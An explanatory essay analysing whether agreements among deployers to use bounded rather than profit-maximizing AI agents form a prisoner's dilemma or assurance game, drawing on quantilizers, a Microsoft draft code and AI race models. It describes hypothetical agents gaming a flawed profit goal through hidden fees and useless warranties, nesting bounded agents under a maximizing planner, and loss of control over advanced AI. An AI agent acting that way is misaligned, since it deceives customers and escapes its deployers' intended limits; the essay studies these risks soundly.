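# Agreements to use limited-ambition AI agents: prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

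## Bounded agents, maximizing agents and the games their deployers may face

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Its deployer, the company, government or person that puts it to work, chooses the goal, the permissions and the limits. Some deployers ask for a result that the agent can reach, after which it stops. Others tell it to push some quantity as high as it can. How well each deployer does depends partly on what its rivals choose, so they might all do better with a restraint agreement, a formal or tacit understanding to use only agents of the limited kind. Whether such an agreement would hold is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

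Suppose two bicycle retailers in the same city each run an agent that sets prices, buys advertising and bargains with suppliers. Each owner can tell the agent to earn 10 million this year and leave prices alone once the forecast reaches that figure, or can simply tell it to raise profit. An agent with the open-ended instruction keeps searching after the sensible savings run out, and may next find a fee that appears on the last page of the checkout, or a warranty on which nobody can successfully claim. Such tricks take money from the rival shop, but they can also lead to refunds and lawsuits for the shop that uses them. Each owner has to choose an instruction without controlling the other's choice, and quite possibly without knowing it.

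### What makes an agent bounded

Unlike a maximizing agent, a bounded agent has a stopping point, either because it can fully meet its goal or because its deployer caps its effort, scope or resources. Several quite different designs are bounded in this sense.

The oldest is the satisficer. The economist Herbert Simon used the word in the 1950s for people who settle for an option that is good enough. Similarly, a satisficing agent accepts any plan whose expected result meets a threshold. This rule excludes only plans that achieve too little, so an agent with a threshold of 10 million could accept a plan that would earn 50 million by fraud.

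Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2015) proposed a design that deals with this. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a list of actions an ordinary actor might take with the probability of each. It ranks those actions by expected return, keeps the best fraction and picks from that fraction at random. With a fraction of one tenth, the bicycle agent would draw from the best tenth of the price plans that human managers tend to write. No plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was among the managers, so a ruinous plan that one manager in a million would try has at most a one in a hundred thousand chance of being drawn, however profitable it looks. A maximizer that ranked the same plan first would choose it every time. The protection depends on the base distribution, so if managers commonly do something harmful, the quantilizer will do it too, perhaps more often than they do.

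Other designs aim at a level or a range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) defines a task by several measured quantities and a set of acceptable totals, called the aspiration set. The agent doesn't try to maximize any of the quantities. In one example, a shopper must bring home ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, for at most one euro apiece. The agent uses a model of its environment to estimate which totals it can still reach from each point, working backwards from the end states. At every step it picks an action, partly at random, then shifts the target for the next step and, if necessary, shrinks it to keep it within reach. The expected totals then provably fall inside the aspiration set. Usually many courses of action would achieve this, so the agent can prefer the more conservative ones.

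The guarantee holds only for a finite environment that the agent's model describes correctly and in which no situation recurs. It also concerns only averages, so it doesn't distinguish an even gamble between nothing and 20 million from a certain 10 million. The extra preference for conservative actions is therefore needed to favor the safer option. Dima and colleagues also note that such goals can serve as subtasks under a higher level that maximizes. This is a problem for a restraint agreement, because a retailer could run twenty bounded agents under one planner instructed to raise profit and still truthfully report that it runs twenty bounded agents.

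A deployer can set simple bounds on an agent without new mathematics, such as a spending limit, a deadline, or access to only the price list. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "domesticity" for the general idea of giving an AI goals that limit the scope of its ambitions and activities.

People think bounded agents are safer because deployers rarely specify everything they care about. An agent that maximizes a flawed description of the goal may score well in a way nobody intended, often by taking extreme actions. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. Goodhart's law describes the same problem, in which a measure stops tracking what people wanted from it once someone optimizes it hard enough. A bound limits how hard the agent optimizes the flawed description, without correcting it. It also lowers performance somewhat, so some deployers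 won't adopt one unless asked.

### A current norm: Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the main terms. Models must work strictly within the bounds that operators request, may not expand their goals on their own, and may not resist correction or shutdown by authorized people. Any sub-agent to which a model delegates work must operate under limits at least as strict, which addresses part of the problem of bounded agents nested in a larger system. A model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (*THE Journal*, September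 2026).

For the bicycle agent, that last rule would mean reporting that it cannot reach 10 million by permitted means, then stopping. The rule does bound the agent, but it limits means more than ambition. An operator who asks for as much profit as possible within the rules still has a maximizing agent. Mustafa Suleyman, as head of Microsoft AI, took a broader position when he announced a new team, saying that superintelligence should not be unbounded, according to dig.watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on the draft and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, but no rival has to promise anything in return. A restraint agreement could borrow such terms, but it would have to bind, or at least reassure, several deployers.

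### Four payoffs and five games

If each retailer picks either a bounded or a maximizing agent, four outcomes are possible. A payoff is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for one deployer, with everything counted that the deployer cares about: profit, legal bills, reputation, conscience if it has one. Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs. R is what a deployer gets when both are bounded, T what it gets when it alone maximizes, P what it gets when both maximize, and S what it gets when it alone is bounded. Here is one set of values, in millions, for either retailer:

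| | Rival's agent is bounded | Rival's agent maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Own agent is bounded** | R = 10 | S = 4 |
| **Own agent maximizes** | T = 13 | P = 6 |

A retailer's best response is the choice that pays it most given its rival's choice, found by reading down a column. Against a bounded rival, maximizing pays 13 and restraint pays 10. Against a maximizing rival, maximizing pays 6 and restraint pays 4. Maximizing is the best response in both cases, so both retailers end up with 6, although each would get 10 if both chose restraint. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither retailer can gain by changing only its own choice. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either retailer could raise its payoff from 10 to 13 by maximizing.

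Which game the deployers face depends on whether R exceeds T, whether S exceeds P, and whether both deployers prefer joint restraint to joint maximizing. These conditions distinguish five games.

| Game | Ordering of payoffs | Equilibrium | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both maximize | Two suspects in separate cells: confessing shortens each one's sentence whatever the other does |
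| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R > T and P > S, with R > P | Both bounded, or both maximize | Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but one who expects the other to wander off will take a hare |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | Both bounded | Two neighbours each clear the snow from their own steps, whether or not the other bothers |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Exactly one maximizes | Two drivers speed toward each other, and each hopes the other will swerve |
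| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both maximize | Two collectors discuss a swap, and each would rather keep what he has |

(The table leaves out equilibria in which players choose at random.)

Fairly small changes to the bicycle trade move it from one row to another. The payoffs of 13, 10, 6 and 4 make a prisoner's dilemma. If customers and the consumer authority punish a shop that is alone in using checkout tricks, so that T falls from 13 to 8, each retailer wants to do whatever the other does, and the game becomes an assurance game. If disgusted customers also leave a maximizing shop for the restrained one, raising S from 4 to 7, restraint is best whatever the other shop does, and the game is harmony. Chicken arises from the original figures if two maximizing agents drive each other into a price war that leaves each shop with 1, because a shop facing a maximizing rival then does better to stay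 restrained and keep its 4. And if the agents mostly find honest savings that both shops get to keep, P may rise to 11, above R. The game is then deadlock, and neither retailer wants a restraint agreement.

These payoffs are the deployers' and reflect customers' interests only as far as they affect the shops, which is a significant omission in retail. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which is about competition between AI developers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note that a price war is a collective problem for the firms in it but mostly good for buyers. Antitrust law exists to preserve that competition. If two shops "restrained" their agents by agreeing not to undercut each other, R would be above P, but the shops would be running a cartel. The paper also distinguishes cooperation on safety from an end to competition, and the same distinction applies to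 agents. Deployers can agree to rule out hidden fees and runaway goals while their agents continue to compete on price.

### Where the assurance game comes from

The hunting story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). To catch a deer, every hunter had to keep to his post. But if a hare passed within reach of one of them, he would chase it and, having caught it, care little that his companions had lost their prey. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), the philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that theorists of the social contract had focused too much on the prisoner's dilemma and too little on the stag hunt. In the usual version of the stag hunt, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, so T equals P. For retailers, T is usually higher than P, because a maximizing agent gains more against a shop that is not fighting back.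 Their game therefore needs the looser ordering in the table, which allows T and P to differ.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished the two games in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), using the example of saving for future generations. In what he called the isolation paradox, each person prefers not to save, whatever the others do, so a promise that everyone else will save isn't enough and only enforcement helps. In the assurance problem, each person is willing to save if the others do, so the promise is enough if people believe it.

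### What each game calls for

Sen's distinction is the practical reason for asking which game deployers face. In the prisoner's dilemma, telling one retailer that the other has a bounded agent doesn't encourage restraint, because it only confirms that the retailer can get 13 by maximizing. The agreement has to change the payoffs. If a contract required any shop that maximizes to pay 4 million, the 13 would fall to 9 and the 6 to 2, and restraint would be the better choice against either kind of rival. Most of the difficulty lies in detecting the breach and collecting the money.

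In the assurance game, nobody wants to break an agreement that the others are keeping, but the agreement can still fail if deployers fear that others are breaking it. Deployers can reduce that fear by showing what they are running, for example by allowing inspection of an agent's instructions and logs or by using an auditor whom both sides trust. Askell and colleagues observe that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt (an assurance game), but only some adjustments that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. Because the point is about payoffs and probabilities in general, it applies to agents as well as to development races.

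Always preparing for a prisoner's dilemma has its own risks. Penalties cost money to run, and an agreement that waits for a working system of fines may never start, even when a site visit would have been enough. Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as if only profit drove them can be self-fulfilling, and that a company that visibly loses trust in another gives the other a reason to lose trust in return. In an assurance game, that is enough to make both sides switch to maximizing agents. The opposite mistake does more obvious harm, since a retailer that relies on goodwill in a prisoner's dilemma ends up with 4 while its rival takes 13.

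In a harmony game, deployers need no agreement, but they may need information. A shop owner who has not noticed how much the checkout tricks cost in refunds may believe the game is a prisoner's dilemma and act accordingly. Askell and colleagues mention similar cases in development races, where companies misjudge the value of cooperating and correcting the mistake solves the problem. The same remedy works for the choice of agent if deployers are in fact mistaken. In chicken, deployers need a way to settle who holds back, or penalties that make holding back worthwhile for both. In deadlock, deployers will not restrain themselves, so if their agents harm the public, someone else has to impose limits.

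### From development races to the choice of agent

Most of the argument over which game applies has concerned companies and states racing to build AI. Askell and colleagues say a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in safe and responsible development at an acceptable level, and defects if it lets that level drop to move faster. In their account, five things make cooperation more attractive: greater trust (the probability a company assigns to the others' cooperating), a higher R, a higher S, a lower T and a lower P. They do not settle on a single game. In the race to the bottom they describe, the only equilibrium is for everybody to cut corners, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But their definition of a collective action problem requires only that each company wants to defect given what it expects the others to do, while an older definition by Jon Elster required that it wants to defect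 whatever the others do. An assurance game in which each company expects the others to defect is therefore a collective action problem under their definition but not under Elster's.

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that if the technology endangers whoever builds it, coming first may not benefit the winner, and slowing down can serve a racer's own interest. She thought observers had been too quick to assume an arms race. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a similar argument about the United States and China in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They argued that the power that makes superintelligence tempting also makes a race toward it dangerous to the racers, which leaves the two states in a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

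The payoff table and the reasoning about best responses carry over to deployers choosing agents, but the size of the temptation to defect does not. Askell and colleagues assume that the company that gets there first gains at least a moderate advantage, though they grant that this advantage may not exist. A retailer choosing instructions for a pricing agent is not racing to finish first. It can switch to a maximizing agent in an afternoon and switch back the next week, so it can easily break an agreement and return to it.

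Their model also treats cooperation as all or nothing, a simplification they acknowledge. With agents, this obscures the fact that a profit target limits an agent only if the agent can reach it. If a retailer sets its agent a target of 10 million but earns only 4 million because its rival maximizes, the agent has no reason to stop pushing for more. A target by itself may therefore stop limiting the agent just when the rival defects, whereas a cap on budget or permissions stays in place.

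The step that turned the race into an assurance game is the hardest to apply to pricing agents. Grace, and Katzke and Futerman, could appeal to a disaster that would hit the winner along with everyone else. The owner of a pricing agent risks refunds, fines and a bad reputation, and a bicycle shop owner will prefer restraint only if those outweigh an extra 3 million a year.

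## How harm to one's own deployer decides which game is played

Whether a bicycle shop owner prefers restraint depends on what a maximizing agent earns for the shop and what it costs that same shop. Four quantities, all in millions a year, make the comparison exact:

- Own harm, h, is the expected cost that a maximizing agent brings on the deployer that uses it, such as refunds, fines and lost regular customers, each weighted by its probability.
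- Lead gain, a, is what a deployer gains by maximizing, before own harm, when its rival's agent is bounded.
- Catch-up gain, c, is what a deployer gains by maximizing, before own harm, when its rival's agent maximizes too.
- Rival's damage, x, is what a deployer loses because its rival maximizes.

If each shop earns R when both are restrained, the other three payoffs are:

- T = R + a − h (it alone maximizes)
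- S = R − x (it alone is bounded)
- P = R − x + c − h (both maximize)

If its rival uses a bounded agent, a shop that chooses a maximizing agent over a bounded one changes its payoff by T − R = a − h, where a is the gain from taking the lead and h is the harm the shop's own agent does to it. If the rival uses a maximizing agent, the change is P − S = c − h, where c is the gain from catching up. The damage done by the rival's agent doesn't affect either difference, because the shop suffers it whichever agent it uses.

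### How the game changes as own harm rises

Suppose joint restraint earns each shop 10, the lead gain is 4, the catch-up gain is 6 and the rival's damage is 7. Then S = 3, T = 14 − h and P = 9 − h. (The earlier table had slightly different payoffs and did not separate own harm from the rest.)

| Own harm | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 2 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
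| h = 5 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 3 | Assurance game |
| h = 7 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Harmony |

When own harm is 2, the checkout tricks gain a shop more than they lose it, whatever the other shop does. When own harm is 5, a shop that maximizes alone gains 4 and loses 5, so it would rather match a restrained rival. If the rival's agent has already taken its customers, maximizing wins back 6 and still loses only 5, so the shop would rather match a maximizing rival too. When own harm is 7, it exceeds both gains, so the owner keeps the bounded agent even beside a maximizing rival, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

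The game changes when the harm to one's own deployer rises above 4 (the lead gain), and again when it rises above 6 (the catch-up gain). It is an assurance game only between those two values.

### Danger to the user is not enough for an assurance game

When the lead gain and the catch-up gain are both 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with own harm at 3.9 and harmony with own harm at 4.1. No level of harm produces an assurance game, because the harm that makes a shop unwilling to maximize first also makes it unwilling to maximize second. A technology that is dangerous to its user therefore need not create a stag hunt. If only the danger increases, deployers go from needing penalties to needing no agreement at all.

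The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) found the same jump in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, which models a process where an AI system designs a better successor, which then does the same. Two parties each decide whether to start such a process. Starting is worth 1 to the party that starts and causes expected damage r to both parties, so if both start, each suffers 2r. At r = 1/4, both prefer that both go ahead, which the earlier table calls deadlock. At r = 3/4, they face a prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3/2, neither should start, whatever the other does. The lead gain and the catch-up gain are both 1, so the dilemma turns into harmony at r = 1.

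Conitzer then changes one assumption and supposes that self-improvement processes either always end in disaster or never do, and that nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger, so the damage is r whether one party starts or both do. At r = 3/2, starting gives a party −1/2 whatever its rival does, while holding back gives it 0 if the rival also holds back and −3/2 if the rival starts. Each party does best by matching its rival, which makes this an assurance game. Raising r further never turns it into harmony, because a party whose rival has started faces the whole danger anyway and can still gain the benefit of 1 by starting too.

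Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may have been built of extremely flammable material. If it was, one tenant's candle will burn down the whole house, so a tenant whose neighbor lights candles loses nothing further by lighting some too. Conitzer finds it odd that both tenants would end up lighting candles, since not lighting them seems the natural starting point. His best explanation is that they used to light tiny candles, which did no damage, and still expect each other to light candles now that only big ones are for sale. Similarly, shop owners have always told their staff to raise profit, which was fairly safe while the staff were people with limited time and some shame, and each owner may expect the other to give an agent the same instruction.

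Conitzer thinks the truth about self-improvement probably lies between his two extremes. If a second process adds half as much danger as the first, his payoffs give a prisoner's dilemma from r = 2/3 to r = 1, an assurance game from 1 to 2, and harmony above 2. Which game is played therefore depends as much on how much harm the second maximizer adds as on how much the first one causes.

### Two ways to get an assurance game

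This can happen when catching up is worth more than leading. A bicycle manufacturer might give a discount to any shop that sells a thousand of its bicycles a year. If both shops sell slightly more than that, an extra hundred sales earn a shop only the margin on those bicycles. But a shop that loses a hundred sales to a maximizing rival also loses the discount on all the rest, so it gains more by winning those customers back than by taking a hundred from the rival in the first place. Fixed rents and loan conditions can have the same effect. The next section covers the evidence on how large these gains are.

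The other way is for the second maximizer to do itself less harm than the first. Suppose both gains are 4 and own harm is 5, made up of 1 in refunds and 4 in the expected cost of a city ban on automated pricing. Misbehavior by either shop would bring the ban on both. A shop that maximizes alone gains 4 and loses 5. If its rival already maximizes, it faces the ban anyway, so maximizing gains it 4 and costs it only the 1 in refunds. If a maximizing rival does a shop 7 in damage, including the ban, the payoffs are T = 9, R = 10, P = 6 and S = 3, which is an assurance game. The model can keep a single h if the 4 in harm that the second maximizer avoids counts as part of its catch-up gain.

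Kunreuther and Heal (2002) worked out this second route for airline security in *Interdependent Security*. They asked whether an airline would pay to screen the bags it checks in when a bomb could also arrive in a bag transferred from another airline. They had in mind Pan Am flight 103, which was destroyed in 1988 by a bomb that had been checked in elsewhere. In their main example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of checking in a bomb, a bomb costs it 1,000, and an unscreened partner passes one on with probability 20%. Screening costs 95. If the partner screens, screening removes an expected loss of 100, but if the partner doesn't, the airline has a 20% chance of being bombed anyway, so screening saves only 80. Screening is therefore worth the money only if the partner does it too, so either both airlines screen or neither does.

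In their example, skipping the screening saves 95 whatever the partner does, so the lead gain and the catch-up gain are equal before harm. The result is an assurance game solely because they assume the disaster can happen to an airline only once. With two airlines, both outcomes are equilibria when screening costs between 80 and 100, and with ten, this still holds between about 82 and 100. The theory applies to agents wherever the harm is a single event that a rival can also cause.

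Bankruptcy is such an event, and *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) includes organizations at risk of it among its applications. It may be the most realistic version for a small deployer. Suppose that checkout tricks pay at once but the fines come two years later, and that competing with a maximizing rival gives a shop a one in four chance of closing before then. The owner's expected fine then falls from 5 to 3.75, which is less than the gain of 4 from the tricks. The owner would not use the tricks against a restrained rival, because the expected fine would still be 5.

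### Chicken, deadlock and unequal deployers

If leading is worth more than catching up, moderate own harm produces a game of chicken. For example, swapping the two gains, so that a = 6 and c = 4, and setting own harm at 5 gives T = 11, R = 10, S = 3 and P = 2. This could happen if hidden fees work only while shoppers aren't expecting them. The first shop to add a fee profits, but once both shops do it, shoppers learn to read the last page of the checkout, and the second shop gains less than it pays in refunds. Each shop wants to be the only one that maximizes. Assuring one shop that the other is restrained would then do harm, because the shop would learn that it can profit by maximizing.

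The game is a deadlock when the lead gain exceeds own harm and the catch-up gain exceeds own harm plus the rival's damage. If the rival's damage, x, falls from 7 to 3 in the original example, with own harm, h, still at 2, the payoffs are T = 12, P = 11, R = 10 and S = 7. Both shops then do better with two maximizing agents than with two bounded ones. If x stays at 3 and h rises, the game is a deadlock until h reaches 3, a prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 4, an assurance game from 4 to 6, and harmony above 6.

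A game about AI development shows how slowly accumulating harm can hide that first change. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. The payoffs for a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is deadlock. But unsafe play also adds to a player's own risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who always play safe expect 59 each, and two who always play unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss. Joint safety is therefore better once the risk exceeds about 13%, although unsafe play still gives the higher immediate payoff in every round. The same reasoning applies to any deployer that judges its agent by monthly profit while warranty claims build up for the following year.

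All these examples treat the two deployers as alike. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety risks as games, makes the same simplification, arguing that a regulator and a firm of very unequal power can still face the same underlying dilemma. With restraint agreements, however, differences between the deployers can decide the result. Suppose the gains are again 4 and 6, but one shop has own harm of 2, perhaps because it trades under a name it can abandon, while the other is a family business with own harm of 5. The first shop maximizes whatever the other does. The family business would have matched restraint, but it also matches maximizing, so the first shop ends up with 7 and the family business with 4, when both could have had 10. A single deployer that suffers little from its own agent is enough to spoil what would otherwise be an assurance game. Inspections won't help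 here, but a penalty of more than 2 on the first shop alone would.

If the family business's own harm is 7, it keeps using a bounded agent and earns 3 while the other shop earns 12. It could pay the other shop 3 a year to use one too. The other shop would then have 13 and the family business 7, so both would be better off.

### Why harm to other people leaves the dilemma in place

The customers deceived by the checkout tricks might lose far more than the shops gain. Suppose one maximizing agent costs them 10 million a year. If they never notice or never complain, their loss doesn't affect the shop's payoffs, so own harm is still 2 and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. A benevolent city council would want both agents bounded, but the size of the customers' loss gives neither owner a reason to comply.

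Harm to the other shop doesn't help either. If the damage to the rival rises from 7 to 20, S falls to −10 and P to −6 when own harm is 2. Both shops then have a much stronger reason to want an agreement, but each still gains 2 by breaking it. Warnings about how destructive competition between agents could become may therefore lead to many meetings without producing any restraint.

Harm to outsiders affects the choice of agent only when some of it returns to the deployer, through courts, regulators, departing customers or the owner's conscience. Suppose a liability rule makes the shop pay a fixed share of its customers' 10 million in harm, on top of the 2 million it already suffers. If the share is below 20%, the shop's own harm stays under 4 million and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 20% and 40% it is an assurance game. Above 40% it is a harmony game, even if the shop still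 doesn't pay for most of the damage. With equal gains of 4 million, there would be no assurance range, and the shops would need no agreement once the share passed 20%.

The disaster described in arguments about racing to advanced AI is unusual because it would harm the winner too. The winner's own harm would be large, even though it would be a tiny part of the total.

### At what risk does a race become an assurance game?

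In a simple model, two states can each build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. If neither builds one, both get 0. If both build one, each has an even chance of finishing first. With probability p, the state that finishes first can't control its system, and each state loses D in the resulting catastrophe. Otherwise, that state gains W and the other loses W.

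A state that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which is positive when p is below W/(W + D). If the other state holds back, a state is tempted to build when p is below this threshold and would rather hold back too when p is above it. The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

With W = 10 and D = 90, the payoffs at two levels of risk are:

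| Probability of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −10 | 0 | −18 | −26 | Assurance game |

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. A state can lose only if the other side builds, and the threshold concerns what a state does when the other side holds back. So a government can dread its rival's victory and still face an assurance game, though the dread makes it less willing to rely on the rival's restraint. Which game is played also depends on how large each government believes the risk is, and a later section covers governments that disagree about this.

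Even at a 99% risk of catastrophe, this model doesn't produce harmony. A state whose rival is building still prefers to build, because only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. The risk is p whether one state races or both do, so the second racer gets an even chance at the prize without adding to the danger. The same assumption ruled out harmony in the flammable house case.

Without that assumption, the result changes a great deal. Suppose the loser also finishes its system, which is out of control with the same probability p, independently of the winner's. If an uncontrolled system causes the catastrophe whether it was finished first or second, a second racer adds a lot of danger, and a state does better to stay out even against a racing rival once p exceeds W/D. With D at nine times W, the game is then an assurance game only when p is between 10% and about 11%, and harmony above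 that. If the loser's uncontrolled system would cause the catastrophe only one time in four, the range for the assurance game is 10% to about 44%.

For ordinary agents, the winner-only assumption is hard to defend. A pricing agent can get its shop fined whether or not the shop is ahead, and two misbehaving agents usually lead to two fines. The threshold formula therefore does not apply directly to the bicycle trade, but an owner should still ask how much harm a second agent adds to the harm the first has already caused, which is the comparison behind the formula.

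### The same race as a prisoner's dilemma

A model from RAND, an American policy research organization, seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. That country gets a payoff A and the other gets B. Their chances are equal if they move at the same pace, but a country that alone accelerates has the better chance. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by a fixed amount.

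Suppose A is 100, B is 40, and a slow country has a 20% chance of beating a fast one. Accelerating against a slow rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the shared harm is 10, then T = 78, R = 70, P = 60 and S = 42, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared harm is 30, then T = 58, R = 70, P = 40 and S = 22, and they are in an assurance game. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game and present it as the second of two possible worlds. Despite its title, their report shows only that the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the countries value the better chance of winning more than they fear the added danger.

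This condition has the same form as the threshold W/(W + D), and the harmony game is absent for the same reason. The full shared loss occurs once one country accelerates, so the second country gains 18 by following and adds nothing to the loss. Abraham and colleagues list this all-at-once loss among the assumptions that could change the game. In the example with a shared loss of 30, an additional loss of 20 when both countries accelerate would lower P to 20. That is below S, which is 22, so a country would then hold back whatever its rival did.

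In their appendix, they say that restraint can be the only equilibrium if going slowly makes a country more likely to come first, a condition they consider unrealistic for artificial general intelligence. It is fairly ordinary in retail, where a shop can gain customers because it doesn't cheat them or because its competitor has been closed down for cheating. Their exclusion of harmony therefore shouldn't carry over to agents. They also treat it as certain that somebody will win, but pricing agents may go on competing for years without a winner.

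*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma. In a single encounter between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Destabilizing weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the dilemma worse. Root then adds existential risks that accumulate, and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation. So the RAND papers and their critics largely agree that a great enough danger could end the dilemma, but disagree about whether the danger is that great, or whether governments think it is.

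*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that everyone accelerates in the only equilibrium even though the winners share the risk of catastrophe. It reasons partly that each party sees falling behind as a certain and immediate loss, and catastrophe as only a possible future one. Governments and companies may well think this way. But the conclusion depends on how heavily they weigh harm to themselves, and it wouldn't follow if they weighed that harm heavily enough. A shared risk is compatible with a prisoner's dilemma only when it is smaller than the gain from taking the lead.

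### An argument that stops at the border

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) attacked the dilemma in *Against racing to AGI*, a few months before the first RAND report, which cites them. They start with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing: 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then make two changes.

First, they lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race. They argue that a race would leave less time for safety research and could end in catastrophe, such as loss of control over the AI, its misuse by the winner, or a preventive war started by the side that expects to lose. Second, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain the decisive strategic advantage that supporters of racing assume, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. A rival that is only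 slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, and it could also steal the leading model or sabotage the project.

The final payoffs are T = 3, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is correct in the strict sense, because a country with a restrained rival gets 3 either way. However, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, but only because T and R are tied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but the tie is part of that order. It puts the game on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, and even a slight further advantage for the lone racer would restore the dilemma.

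Their first change, taken alone, lowers P, the payoff when both countries race, from 2 to 1. This makes mutual racing worse but leaves the dilemma in place, because a country with a restrained rival still gets 4 from racing and only 3 from restraint. Danger can deter a country from racing first only if it also lowers the payoff for racing alone. Some of the dangers on their list plausibly would, since a country without competitors can also lose control of its AI or become the target of a preventive strike. If they had subtracted even a little from the lone racer's payoff for those dangers, they would have had a true assurance game.

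They give a separate reason to think two racers are more dangerous than one: racers in a hurry take less care. In the earlier model with W = 10 and D = 90, suppose a lone builder runs a 12% risk of catastrophe. If competition raises that risk above about 22%, a state does better to stay out even when its rival builds, and the game becomes a harmony game. If the risk stays below that level, the game remains an assurance game.

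The two philosophers take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race whatever the country does. They regard that certainty as unrealistic, because a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. That reply is reasonable, but it no longer assumes a single simultaneous choice, in which neither side can react to the other. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) returns to her earlier, more modest point that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish party. This point doesn't depend on influencing anyone. The equivalent question for a deployer is whether own harm exceeds the lead gain, and that remains open even if all its competitors are going fast.

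### The choice of agent as a game

All of these race models concern whether or how fast to build AI. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026), Omer Madmon and Moshe Tennenholtz describe an "agent design game" that is much closer to the choice deployers face. Each player makes its strategic choice before the agents interact, by picking an agent, including its underlying model, instructions and tools. A player's payoff is its average result from the agents' interaction, minus the cost of running its agent.

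In their main example, two parties bargain over a contract through agents. The first party chooses between an expensive, capable model and a cheap one. The second has the same choice and can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. Better models increase the value that the deal creates. The tool adds a little value too, but its main effect is to shift a larger share of the deal to the second party. Each cell gives the first party's payoff, then the second's:

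| | First: cheap | First: expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Second: cheap, tool** | 3.90, 3.90 | 2.51, 5.04 |
| **Second: cheap, no tool** | 4.62, 3.85 | 3.41, 4.81 |
| **Second: expensive, tool** | 4.05, 2.36 | 2.82, 4.64 |
| **Second: expensive, no tool** | 4.84, 2.24 | 3.91, 4.23 |

The first party does better with the cheap model, and the second with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other chooses. They therefore end up with 3.90 each, although they would have got 3.91 and 4.23 if both had used the expensive model without the tool. If the choice is narrowed to those two combinations, both parties' payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma: 4.84, 3.91, 3.90 and 2.51 for the first party, and 5.04, 4.23, 3.90 and 2.24 for the second.

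An agreement on the better outcome would be very fragile, because the first party would gain only 0.01 from it and could gain another 0.93 by breaking it.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider a platform that bans the price tool. Both parties then choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85. Their total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, which is more than the 8.14 they would get from two expensive models. But the second party loses 0.05, so it would have no reason to agree to the ban unless the first party shared some of its gain.

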